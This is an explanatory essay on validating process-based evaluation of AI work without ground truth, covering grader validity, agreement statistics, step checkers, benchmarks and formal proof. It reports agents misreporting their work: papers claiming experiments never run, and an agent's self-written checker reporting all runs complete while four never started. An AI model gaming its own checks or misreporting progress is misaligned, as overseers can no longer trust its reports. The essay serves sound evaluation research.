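# Validating process-based evaluation of AI-generated work without ground truth

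## What does it mean to evaluate a process, and when is such an evaluation valid?

Process-based evaluation means judging work by the reasoning and actions that produced it, whereas output-based evaluation considers only the finished result. A mathematics teacher who gives marks for both the working and the answer uses both. Researchers now apply this distinction to AI systems, which leave a record of written reasoning, program code, calls to outside tools, logs and intermediate results. A grader, which may be a person, a model or a fixed procedure, scores the process from that record. Process-based evaluation is most attractive when there is no ground truth, meaning no trusted correct answer to check a judgement against, but that absence also makes the grader hardest to check.

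*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI-generated papers whose correct results nobody knows. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. Nine AI agents (models that can run code and search the internet on their own) each attempted all 15. For each study, the agent received the original paper with its code and data, and submitted a new paper with its own code and logs. Because there were no known results to compare the papers with, an AI model checked them against the submitted code and logs, using questions that the scientists had reviewed and corrected. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed. In 90, the paper did not match the code; in 85, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence; and in 68, the paper claimed work that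 the agent had never completed.

In one case, an agent planned experiments with four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script covered those families at only one setting. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of runs from the launch script, not the original plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The count alone doesn't reveal this gap, but the record of the agent's work does, because a reader can compare the plan with the script.

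The grading model, GPT-6-Astra, was also one of the nine contestants, and it had the best honesty record, passing on 11 of its 15 papers. It may have deserved that result, but finding out requires evaluating it as a grader.

### Output, record and system

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a general distinction between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A process P produces an output O, and an evaluator who wants to know whether O has a property X can examine O, P, or both. In Carlsmith's example, O is a string theory textbook and X is accuracy. The evaluator can read the book and try to follow the physics, or ask about the reputation of the professors who wrote it and how it was peer reviewed.

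How much the logs can establish depends on the choice of X. The logs in the case above are strong evidence about the agent's honesty, since they show what it ran. They are much weaker evidence when X is the truth of a claim about plasma physics, because an agent can report faithfully on a badly conceived experiment.

Most real judgements mix the two kinds of evidence. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't have invented it. The same story would be very weak evidence if Bob were a superintelligence, because how strongly an output supports a conclusion depends on what the evaluator believes about its source.

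When evaluating AI-generated work, "process" can mean the record of how a particular piece was produced or the system that produced it. The textbook example blurs this distinction, since the professors' reputation describes the people who wrote the book, not how they wrote chapter four. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research a question and write a report, examines the record. It scores the research separately from the report, penalizing repeated queries, circular searches and retrieved material that the agent never used. It also checks whether the report reflects what the agent found during its research.

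Carlsmith writes mostly about evaluating the system, which he treats as a question of generalisation. He asks how an AI will behave on tasks where people cannot judge its output, given its behaviour on tasks where they can. For example, if people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train the AI on level one, test it on level two, and cautiously infer how well it will do on level three.

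The discussion below focuses on the working record, but it also considers the system that produced it, because a record is less trustworthy if the system would falsify it.

### Good and bad routes to the same answer

Reasoning may be sound or unsound, and a result right or wrong.

| | Right result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | A correct derivation from true premises | A careful analysis of a sample that happened to mislead |
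| **Unsound reasoning** | Deleting the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | Deleting the twos in 12/24 to get 1/4 |

An answer key lets a marker tell right answers from wrong ones (the table's columns), but not sound methods from unsound ones (its rows). A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by deleting the sixes gets full credit because the answer is correct, and the fault stays hidden until the pupil tries the same method on 12/24 and gets 1/4 instead of 1/2. A marker who looks only at results will also penalize sound work that reaches a wrong answer (the top right cell), which includes a good deal of honest science.

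Setting more problems helps less than one might hope. Let *s* be the share of an agent's solutions that rest on sound reasoning, *a* the chance that a sound solution is right, and *b* the chance that an unsound one is. Then

accuracy = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

Accuracy alone can't tell us how often an agent reasons soundly, because it also depends on how often sound and unsound reasoning each lead to a correct answer. Even if sound reasoning always does, an agent with 70% accuracy could reason soundly 70% of the time and be wrong otherwise, or reason soundly only 40% of the time and be right in half of the remaining cases.

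For language models *b* can be large. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) gives the example of a widely used test item that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model that has stored the definition can answer without reasoning. Other items can be answered by word association, and even a hard problem may require only recall if the test questions, or thousands like them, were in the training data. The paper therefore ranks claims about reasoning by the evidence behind them. At level 0, researchers report only final answers. At level 1, they also publish the model's reasoning but do not test it. The paper still counts this as weak evidence, because a model can compose a plausible rationale after reaching its answer. At level 2, someone also verifies the steps.

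Even verified steps leave a question open. Written reasoning can be sound without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what in fact determined the output, and it can be faithful and wrong. (Nwadike and colleagues call sound reasoning "valid". In measurement that word has another meaning, which comes up below.)

Without ground truth, the evaluator cannot see the columns of the table either, so a process score often has to serve as evidence about the result as well. The strength of that evidence depends on the gap between *a* and *b*. A good process is a strong reason to believe the conclusion where careful work is usually right and careless work usually is not. It is a much weaker reason in a young field where careful people are often wrong.

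### Why the answer may be missing

Sometimes nobody knows the answer yet, as with the 15 follow-up studies. An evaluator can store the grader's scores now and compare them with any answers other scientists eventually find.

Sometimes the answer exists but is impractical to obtain. Carlsmith gives the example of business strategies. An evaluator could wait to see which ones make money, but each trial takes a long time and gives a single data point. The evaluator could still get answers for a small sample this way. In other cases, getting the answer is dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) considers how to get direct feedback on whether a superintelligent AI has the goals its makers intended. The obvious experiment is to deploy the AI and watch what it does, but this may be catastrophic if its goals are not the intended ones.

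Experts may also disagree, which leaves several answer keys. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI models as graders of medical text, reports that one grader agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Carlsmith thinks lasting disagreement of this sort distinguishes philosophy and futurism from the empirical sciences, where experiments eventually force people to agree.

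Finally, there may be no correct answer. One of the scientists who read the AI-written papers for Lee and colleagues complained that the papers failed to tell a story. No future experiment will show whether that is correct. A grader can only match the scientist's taste or some other explicit standard.

Whether people would recognise a good answer if they saw one is a separate question. Leike distinguished crisp from fuzzy tasks in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* (2024), and *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) builds on the distinction. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. A task may be crisp even while its answer is unknown, since mathematicians can check a proof of an open conjecture once they have one. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, but people can still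 judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, hardly anyone could write down the rule for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, even though people judge such photographs very well.

Evaluation is difficult for what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main example is estimating, from a large body of studies, how likely the next AI system is to be covertly pursuing its own aims. The studies share methods and assumptions, so a reader who treats ten of them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

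Averaging the judgments of more experts reduces random errors, but not systematic errors that the experts share. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, so polling more of them would only have confirmed the mistake. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 eventually led physicists to abandon the idea.

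### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent gradings give the same result. Lee and colleagues had two AI graders mark the same 52 submissions four times each. GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade all four times to 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude-Opus-5.5 to only 57.7%. Yet Claude-Opus-5.5 was more consistent on individual questions. This happened because a submission must pass every question, so changing one answer can change the overall grade if the submission passes all the other questions. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which score it describes.

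A grader can also be reliably wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) documents AI graders that had self-agreement above 0.95 (1 being perfect) but were severely biased towards answers presented in a particular position.

Validity is how far a score measures what it is meant to measure. The theory comes from psychology, where testers needed it for things like personality that nobody can verify directly, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) notes. Like evaluators without ground truth, those testers had no answer key. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) traces the classical division into content, criterion and construct validity to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the same division to the evaluation of AI agents.

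Content validity is the extent to which the criteria cover the right things. To test it, Lee and colleagues asked the original papers' authors to review AI-written follow-ups, then looked for each criticism in the grading questions. Averaged over papers, the questions covered 97% of the major weaknesses these experts named and 89% of their remarks on scientific quality and impact. The second figure fell to 75% when the remarks were pooled across papers, because the questions missed a larger share of the remarks on papers where the experts made more of them.

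Criterion validity requires scores to agree with an outside standard, measured at the same time or later. Where the grader's questions covered an expert's point, it agreed with the expert on all 41 judgements of whether a paper had met its stated goal, 80% of the major weaknesses, and 69% of the remarks on quality. So the grader did best on what its questions were written to measure, and these figures give little reason to trust its judgement of scientific merit.

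Construct validity requires scores to behave as theory predicts, changing with related measures but not with unrelated factors. A process score should fall when someone deliberately inserts an error (a planted fault), but it should not rise merely because the agent took longer. Lee and colleagues provide some evidence on run length, finding that it was not associated with pass rates for any given agent.

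Checks of this kind are uncommon. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues examined 445 articles on AI benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Counting errors and correcting for chance

A grader can miss faulty work or flag sound work by mistake. Its detection rate is the share of faulty items it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound items it flags. For example, a hypothetical grader might have a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% on a set of 100 research reports, ten of them faulty.

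| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader flags** | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| **Grader passes** | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

More than half of the flags are wrong, even though both rates look good, because sound reports are much more common than flawed ones. An evaluation needs both rates, but studies often measure only one. The expert comparison by Lee and colleagues mainly measures detection, because they counted how many of the experts' criticisms the grader shared but not the faults that only the grader reported.

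The grader's verdict is correct for 89 reports out of 100. That sounds good until one notices that a lazy grader which passes everything would be correct for 90. Cohen's kappa, the usual remedy, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement to expect if the grader scattered its 17 flags at random. Chance would put a flag on a faulty report with probability 0.17 × 0.10 = 0.017, and a pass on a sound one with probability 0.83 × 0.90 = 0.747, so *p*ₑ = 0.764. Kappa is then (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or about 0.53. For the lazy grader *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.90, and kappa is zero, as it should be.

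Kappa has a drawback too, because it changes with the proportion of reports that are faulty. If the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same but 50 of the 100 reports are faulty, kappa rises to 0.70, though the grader is no better than before. Statisticians therefore devised the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* (Chen, Faris and colleagues, 2009) discusses. With two categories, PABAK fixes chance agreement at one half, so it equals 2*p*ₒ − 1. For the original 100 reports, that gives 0.78.

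PABAK can be more misleading than the kappa it is meant to correct. The lazy grader's PABAK is 0.80, higher than that of the grader that finds faults. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which uses PABAK to compare an AI grader with human annotators, takes 0.70 or more as evidence of strong agreement, and the lazy grader would meet that threshold. The two statistics also diverge in real data. In *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders*, a study of automated prompts for doctors, one reminder has a kappa of 0.10 and a PABAK of 0.85.

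*Virtual audits of the urban streetscape* recommends reporting both. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a further safeguard, computing agreement separately for each category. In the example, agreement is 0.59 on faulty reports and 0.94 on sound ones. Separate figures expose the lazy grader, which scores zero on the faulty reports.

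### Checking the grader without the answers

This arithmetic assumed that somebody knew which ten reports were faulty. Without ground truth, nobody does, so we can't check the grader in the usual way. That would require the correct answers, and we need a grader because we don't have them.

Without ground truth, the natural substitute is an expert's verdict. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* explains that statisticians often call a rater's agreement with a gold standard "validity", and agreement between two raters without one "reliability". If the expert is just another fallible rater, a measure of validity can therefore become a measure of reliability, and the change is easy to miss because the formulas and numbers stay the same.

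Suppose the experts overlook three of the ten faulty reports. A perfect grader flags all ten, but three of its flags count as false alarms when it is compared with the experts, while a grader that misses only those three gets a perfect score. We should expect this on fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks, where human error is systematic. Choosing the grader that agrees most with the experts would then mean choosing the one that repeats their mistakes.

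Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers cannot directly measure how well an AI system generalises to the true task unless they can evaluate its performance on that task. They can test a grader on stand-in tasks with known answers, and Carlsmith hopes that automated research will make such experiments plentiful. But even with many experiments, researchers still need some reason to think that a grader that works on the stand-in tasks will also work on tasks where they cannot check it.

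## How are the individual steps of a solution checked?

Researchers mainly use mathematics as the stand-in task for testing graders of reasoning, because solutions divide into steps and most problems have an answer key. The usual tool is a step checker, a model that scores each step of a solution. Machine-learning papers call it a process reward model because developers also use its scores as rewards when training other models.

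### From steps to a score

A step checker receives a problem and a written solution. Software first splits the solution into steps, usually at blank lines. Some models leave a blank line after every sentence while others write long paragraphs, so *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to re-split the solutions into more even steps. It discarded any solution whose final answer changed during the re-splitting.

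The checker then gives each step a score, ideally the probability that the step is correct. Some newer checkers write an explanation before judging each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compares whole solutions by multiplying their step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct. The other common rule is to take the lowest step score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for checkers that classify steps as right or wrong, and the minimum for those that output other kinds of scores.

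The product and the minimum can rank solutions differently. Suppose a 20-step solution scores 0.95 on every step, and a three-step solution scores 0.99, 0.99 and 0.5. The short solution has the higher product (0.49 against 0.36), because small doubts add up over 20 steps, but the long one has the higher minimum (0.95 against 0.5), because one step in the short solution is as likely to be wrong as right.

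The following solution to 2(*x* − 3) = 10 reaches the correct answer, 8, so it would pass a check against an answer key, but a step checker should reject it.

| Step | Line written | Does it follow from the line before? | Value of *x* it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*x* + 6 = 10 | No, the 6 should be negative | 2 |
| 2 | 2*x* = 16 | No, subtracting 6 from both sides leaves 4 | 8 |
| 3 | *x* = 8 | Yes | 8 |

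The two sign errors cancel. A good checker might score the steps 0.1, 0.2 and 0.95. The product is then 0.019 and the minimum is 0.1, so either rule would reject the solution.

It is less clear how the checker should treat step 3, which is true and follows from step 2 but rests on two mistakes. Lightman and colleagues avoided the question by labelling steps only up to the first error. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, count every step that derives from a mistake as wrong. Neither convention suits a model that goes back to fix its own mistakes, as current models often do. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore estimate the probability that each step breaks a sound argument and the probability that it repairs a broken one. *GPRM* (2026) judges a step partly by whether later steps make reasonable use of it,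 so the checker cannot score a step until the solution is complete.

### Human marks and sampled continuations

A checker has to learn from labelled steps. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get more out of each label, the team favoured solutions that their current checker rated highly but whose final answers were wrong, since the checker must have missed a mistake in them. This selection rule requires an answer key, and it would skip the example above, where the answer is right.

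Labelling on this scale is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the people with sampling. To label a step, a model writes *K* fresh continuations from that point, and the step's value is the share of them that reach the known answer:

*v* = (number of continuations that end in *a*\*) / *K*,

where *a*\* is the correct answer. Many researchers turn this share into a yes-or-no label. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight continuations and got the best results by calling a step correct if even one of them succeeded.

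No person marks any steps, but the method still depends on ground truth because its formula uses the correct answer, *a*\*. It can't run on a problem whose answer nobody knows.

Another problem is that the share of successful continuations measures how promising a position is, not whether the last step was correct. In the example, nearly every continuation from step 2 will reach *x* = 8, so step 2 gets a value close to 1 even though it is wrong. Most continuations from step 1 will end at *x* = 2, but if one of the eight restarts from the original equation, step 1 counts as correct too. Neither step is then labeled as an error in the training data. The opposite mistake happens on hard problems, where a correct step gets a zero because the sampling model can't finish the solution.

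Sampling also takes a lot of compute. *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 10,000 problems, each with ten solutions of eight steps, and counts 800,000 continuations, or one per step. Sampling eight per step would require 6.4 million.

### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench is the standard test of step checkers. It contains 3,400 solutions that twelve openly available models wrote to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. For each solution, the checker must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none.

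The labels come from experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics. Three experts marked each solution independently, and Zheng and colleagues added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. The experts also hesitated over hard problems when they weren't sure of the right approach, so the team gave them reference solutions. Even specialists therefore needed something close to an answer key to find mistakes in someone else's work. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may include the hardest problems, and that some labels may still be wrong.

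The main score is called F1. It is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on faulty solutions and one on fully correct solutions. A checker that finds the first error in 60% of the faulty solutions and passes 90% of the correct ones gets

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.90 / (0.60 + 0.90) = 0.72,

or 72 on the usual scale of 100. (In other fields F1 usually combines precision and recall, so the numbers aren't comparable.) The first accuracy is stricter than a detection rate, because the checker must find the right step as well as raise the alarm. The second is one minus the false-alarm rate. A lazy checker that passes everything scores 0% and 100%, and its F1 is zero.

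Unlike kappa, this F1 score doesn't change with the share of faulty solutions in the test, so it doesn't show how many flags will be false alarms when faults are rare.

Zhang and colleagues used ProcessBench to compare checkers trained on labels from different sources. A checker trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K scored 56.5. One trained on 860,000 examples whose steps were judged by a language model scored 46.5, and one trained on the same 860,000 labelled by sampled continuations scored 40.1. The human labels came from one dataset of competition problems, yet their advantage was largest on harder problems from other sources.

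The team then kept only the examples on which the language model and the continuations agreed about where the error was. This filter removed about 60% of the data, and training on the rest worked about as well as training on the language model's labels alone. A larger training run with the same filter produced Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored 78.3. The filter still requires an answer key, because the continuations are scored against it.

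### Labels without an answer key

Two recent methods make labels without using any known answers. In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), one model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A second model, Qwen3-32B, then checked every solution 16 separate times, calling each step correct or incorrect, and the majority verdict became the step's label. For each solution, the researchers randomly picked one written check that matched the majority on every step and used it as a training example. They trained a smaller checker on about 63,000 of these examples.

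That checker scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, and 63.9 with one check per solution instead of 16. A version in which Qwen3-32B saw the correct final answer while checking scored 66.4. Rahman and colleagues think that seeing the answer biases the verifier towards approving bad steps when the solution's final answer is right and rejecting good ones when it is wrong. This is plausible, and a verifier with that bias would probably miss the cancelling sign errors. But a lead of 1.1 points on 3,400 test cases could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that repeated checking did about as well as seeing the answer.

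The researchers also labeled 788 steps by hand without seeing the machine's labels. The majority verdict matched the researchers' labels on 89% of steps, and a single check matched them on 76%.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) check steps using the probabilities that a language model assigns to its next word, rather than asking the model for a verdict. They insert a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error, then look up the probabilities the model assigns to those signs. They repeat this for every possible position of the first error, including the case with no error.

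For the three-step example, suppose the model gives a minus sign probability 0.6 after step 1. If step 1 carries a plus, a minus after step 2 has probability 0.5, and if both carry a plus, a minus after step 3 has probability 0.1. The candidates then score as follows:

- first error at step 1: 0.6
- first error at step 2: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2
- first error at step 3: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02
- no error: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18

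The paper adds logarithms, which gives the same ranking. The baseline picks the highest score for each solution separately. The new method joins several marked solutions into one sequence, so the model processes the earlier solutions and their signs before the next one. It then trains a checker to propose error positions that make the whole sequence probable. An extra term in the objective discourages the checker from converging on one guess too early.

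This method can give a string a very high score just because every solution in it has its error at the same position. The model picks up the pattern and predicts that it will continue, so Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a correction.

Their checker beat the baseline on all four parts of ProcessBench, with an average score of about 48 against 37. It scored well below ScalePRM, and also below the checker that learned from human labels, which scored 56.5. Its training solutions came from PRM800K without their labels, although OpenAI's researchers had used an answer key to choose many of those solutions.

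Both methods base their labels on a language model's own judgments. Voting over 16 checks removes occasional errors, but if Qwen3-32B gets a theorem wrong, it will probably do so in most of the 16 checks. Researchers can now make step labels without ground truth, but they still need it to test whether the labels are accurate. The evidence that either method works comes from people, who marked the 788 steps and labelled ProcessBench using reference solutions.

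### What happens on harder problems

Step checkers get worse as problems get harder. The table gives their F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench, ordered from easiest to hardest, left to right. The first row instead shows how often solutions with a correct final answer contained a faulty step.

| | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
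| Right answers with a faulty step | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |
| Math-Shepherd checker | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
| Checker trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

GPT-4o and o1-mini are general models that were given only an instruction to find the first error. The first row matters because right answers are weaker evidence of sound reasoning where the checkers perform worst. On Omni-MATH, slightly more than half of the correct answers from these models rested on a faulty derivation.

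ProcessBench is fairly old, and its solutions came from models much weaker than today's. Hard2Verify is a harder test. For it, Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which require a proof or other open-ended answer. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They failed any step that used a result without properly justifying it, even if the result was true.

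GPT-5 did best at finding the first error, scoring 69.7. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5, down from 58.0. Llama's average accuracy across faulty and correct solutions was still 49%, which, together with its score of 2.5, implies that it located only about one first error in a hundred. Pandit and colleagues found that weak checkers mark nearly every step as correct.

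These results are from October 2025, and the best models have improved a lot since then, but small checkers remain weak on this material. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), a small model scored 72.3 on ProcessBench after its internal activations were adjusted, but a version of the same model that reasons at length before answering scored only 33.4 on Hard2Verify.

Research mathematics is harder still, and the test sets are small. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collects 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results, in which referees had found 24 distinct errors. A checker gets credit for finding an error only if it gives both the location and the right reason. Only three of the 16 proofs are correct, so a false-alarm rate measured on those three can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1.

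Checkers are also worse at finding errors outside mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) left open how far its results would carry to other subjects. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,595 solutions to problems in the sciences and in logic, and both dedicated step checkers and general language models did markedly worse than in mathematics. The dedicated checkers, most of which had learned only from mathematics, tended to overlook errors, while the general models tended to report errors that weren't there.

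### Right answers with flawed derivations

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that includes solutions that reach the correct answer by a wrong method, an error that an answer key cannot catch. In one example, a model asked for the area of a circle with radius 2 uses the circumference formula, 2π*r*, and gets 4π. The correct formula, π*r*², also gives 4π for this radius.

In a preliminary sample of solutions to 2,500 science and engineering problems, human annotators found that 17% had a correct result but a flawed derivation. The finished benchmark has 2,530 solutions to college-level problems, labelled by 18 experts. A grader should approve a solution only if the result is correct and the derivation supports it.

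Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 88.6% of its verdicts correct, and GPT-5 had 88.1%. GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model, was correct 81.6% of the time overall, but only 45.9% of the time on solutions with right answers and flawed derivations. CompassVerifier, a model built specifically for verification, was correct 73% of the time overall and 4.7% of the time on those solutions. It compares answers well but hardly checks the derivation. As with the lazy grader, this weakness isn't visible in the overall percentage.

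A grader's accuracy on PRIME does seem to predict how useful it is for training. Wang and colleagues trained models with rewards from five different graders, and the graders' accuracy on PRIME explained more than 90% of the variation in how well the trained models then performed. But they compared only five graders, and they mostly measured performance by counting correct final answers.

Two design choices limit what PRIME can show about grading without ground truth. First, the graders receive the reference answer, so they always know what result a derivation should reach. Second, to keep the test difficult, Wang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B check each solution eight times and dropped every solution that received the same verdict each time. This removes easy cases, but it also removes any flawed derivation that the model approved all eight times, and repeated checking, as in ScalePRM,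 would never reveal those errors.

### Why choosing the best of *N* answers is a poor test

Before ProcessBench, researchers usually tested step checkers indirectly. A model writes many solutions to a problem, the checker picks the one it scores highest, and the researchers count how often that solution has the right final answer. Lightman and colleagues used this test for their main result. Their checker chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, beating both a grader trained only on final answers and a majority vote.

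Because only the final answer counts, the checker loses a point if it correctly rejects the solution with the cancelling sign errors and there is no better one to choose. A checker that ignores the working and guesses whether the last line is right would gain a point.

Zhang and colleagues showed that ranking sources of labels by choosing the best of eight solutions can be badly misleading. Sampled continuations came first with 65.9%, the language model's labels second with 65.3%, and human labels last with 64.9%, but the order was reversed on ProcessBench. None of the three did better than taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. They also found that four published checkers gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Those checkers were largely grading answers, since the lowest score affects the total most.

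The test also barely separates good checkers from bad ones. Gadetsky and colleagues applied it to several, including Math-Shepherd's and the smaller version of Zhang and colleagues' checker. Math-Shepherd's, which scores 31.5 on ProcessBench, picked correct answers 60.4% of the time, while Zhang and colleagues', which scores 73.5, did so 60.6% of the time.

Gadetsky and colleagues interpret such results differently. They argue that a checker can be useful without pinpointing errors, because users want better answers from it. That is reasonable when someone can confirm that the answers are better. Without an answer key, nobody can confirm this, and evaluators must rely mostly on whether the steps are sound.

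### Formal proof

In formal mathematics, checking the steps is enough to establish that a proof is correct. Lean is a programming language in which people, and increasingly AI systems, write mathematical proofs for a computer to verify. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every inference follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. It would reject the example at step 1, because 2*x* + 6 = 10 doesn't follow from 2(*x* − 3) = 10.

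Lean needs no reference answer, human labels or training data. It doesn't give probabilities, so there are no step scores to multiply and no threshold to choose. Apart from bugs in the kernel, the main loophole is that an author can add an axiom or mark a gap to be filled later, but Lean will list these on request. Lean can check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before, which makes it the clearest case of a process check that establishes a result without ground truth.

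The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 1 − 3 equals 0 by convention. The claim "if *x* − 3 = 0 then *x* = 3" is true of the integers but false of these numbers, since *x* = 1 also satisfies the condition. A wrong choice of number system can turn a true claim into a false one, or a hard problem into an easy one. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because if no object can satisfy a theorem's conditions, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, and every step of that proof will be valid.

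A formal proof may also cover only part of an argument. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes an AI-assisted system for grading research-level solutions that combine ordinary prose, Lean and computer algebra (software that manipulates formulas). Solutions that used both Lean and computer algebra had correct written proofs more often than those that used only one. Lean checks only the statements that someone has formalised, so a grader still has to check whether those are the statements the written proof needs.

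Someone who understands the mathematics therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it relies on. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it requires a judgement about meaning, which the kernel cannot check.

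## How is the working record of a research agent scored?

A step checker can multiply its step scores because one false step invalidates a derivation. Research can succeed despite false steps and often requires them. Suppose an agent has to identify the metal dissolved in a sample. It guesses silver, adds chloride, sees no white precipitate and drops the idea. The guess was wrong, but making and testing it was good practice. Another agent makes the same guess, sees the same clear solution and reports silver anyway. Both records contain the same false hypothesis and sound test, and differ only in what the agent did with the result.

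Scientific papers usually don't show this difference. Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) point out in *MechEvalAgent* that scientists write up an idealised history of their work, without the detours, whereas an agent's record keeps them. They want graders to examine the detours because these show whether the agent changes its hypotheses when the evidence goes against them.

Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-Endedness Bench* that hours without progress may be methodical elimination or aimless thrashing, and they offer some evidence on how to tell which. They compared the best and worst runs on ten tasks in chip design and language-model training. On nine of them, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. On the chip-design tasks, 36% of the agents' experiments were a fourth or later attempt at the same idea, and these produced only 10% of the improvement.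 The length of a run had almost no relation to its success.

Using evidence is also a matter of degree. The grading instructions in *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), a test of agents on physics research, distinguish four levels: the relevant signal exists somewhere in the agent's data, the agent presents that data as evidence, it identifies the signal that matters, and it explains what follows physically. Graders may draw their own plot to check that the signal exists, but the agent gets no credit for something only the grader noticed. This rule is sensible because a grader who knows the subject can easily credit the agent with an inference it never made.

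All of these criteria concern relations between steps, which is why several research groups convert the record into a graph before scoring it.

### Corral: the record as a graph

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used their Corral framework to run agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others require the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the ions in a solution, the structure of a molecule from its spectra, or the layout of a hidden circuit. All the tasks have known answers, so they are stand-in tasks.

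The agents used GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Today's best models are much more capable than all three, so the results come from an older generation of agents.

To analyse how the agents reasoned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate a smaller sample of records, apparently 626, in two passes. In the first, the model read overlapping windows of 20 messages and labelled the steps. The paper lists six labels: hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update and commitment. In the second, the model drew links between the steps, such as "this test addresses that hypothesis" or "this result contradicts it". The instructions to the model treat an update as one of these links, from an old hypothesis to its replacement, rather than as a step. A program then searched each resulting graph of steps and links for fixed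 patterns that the researchers had classified in advance as good or bad practice.

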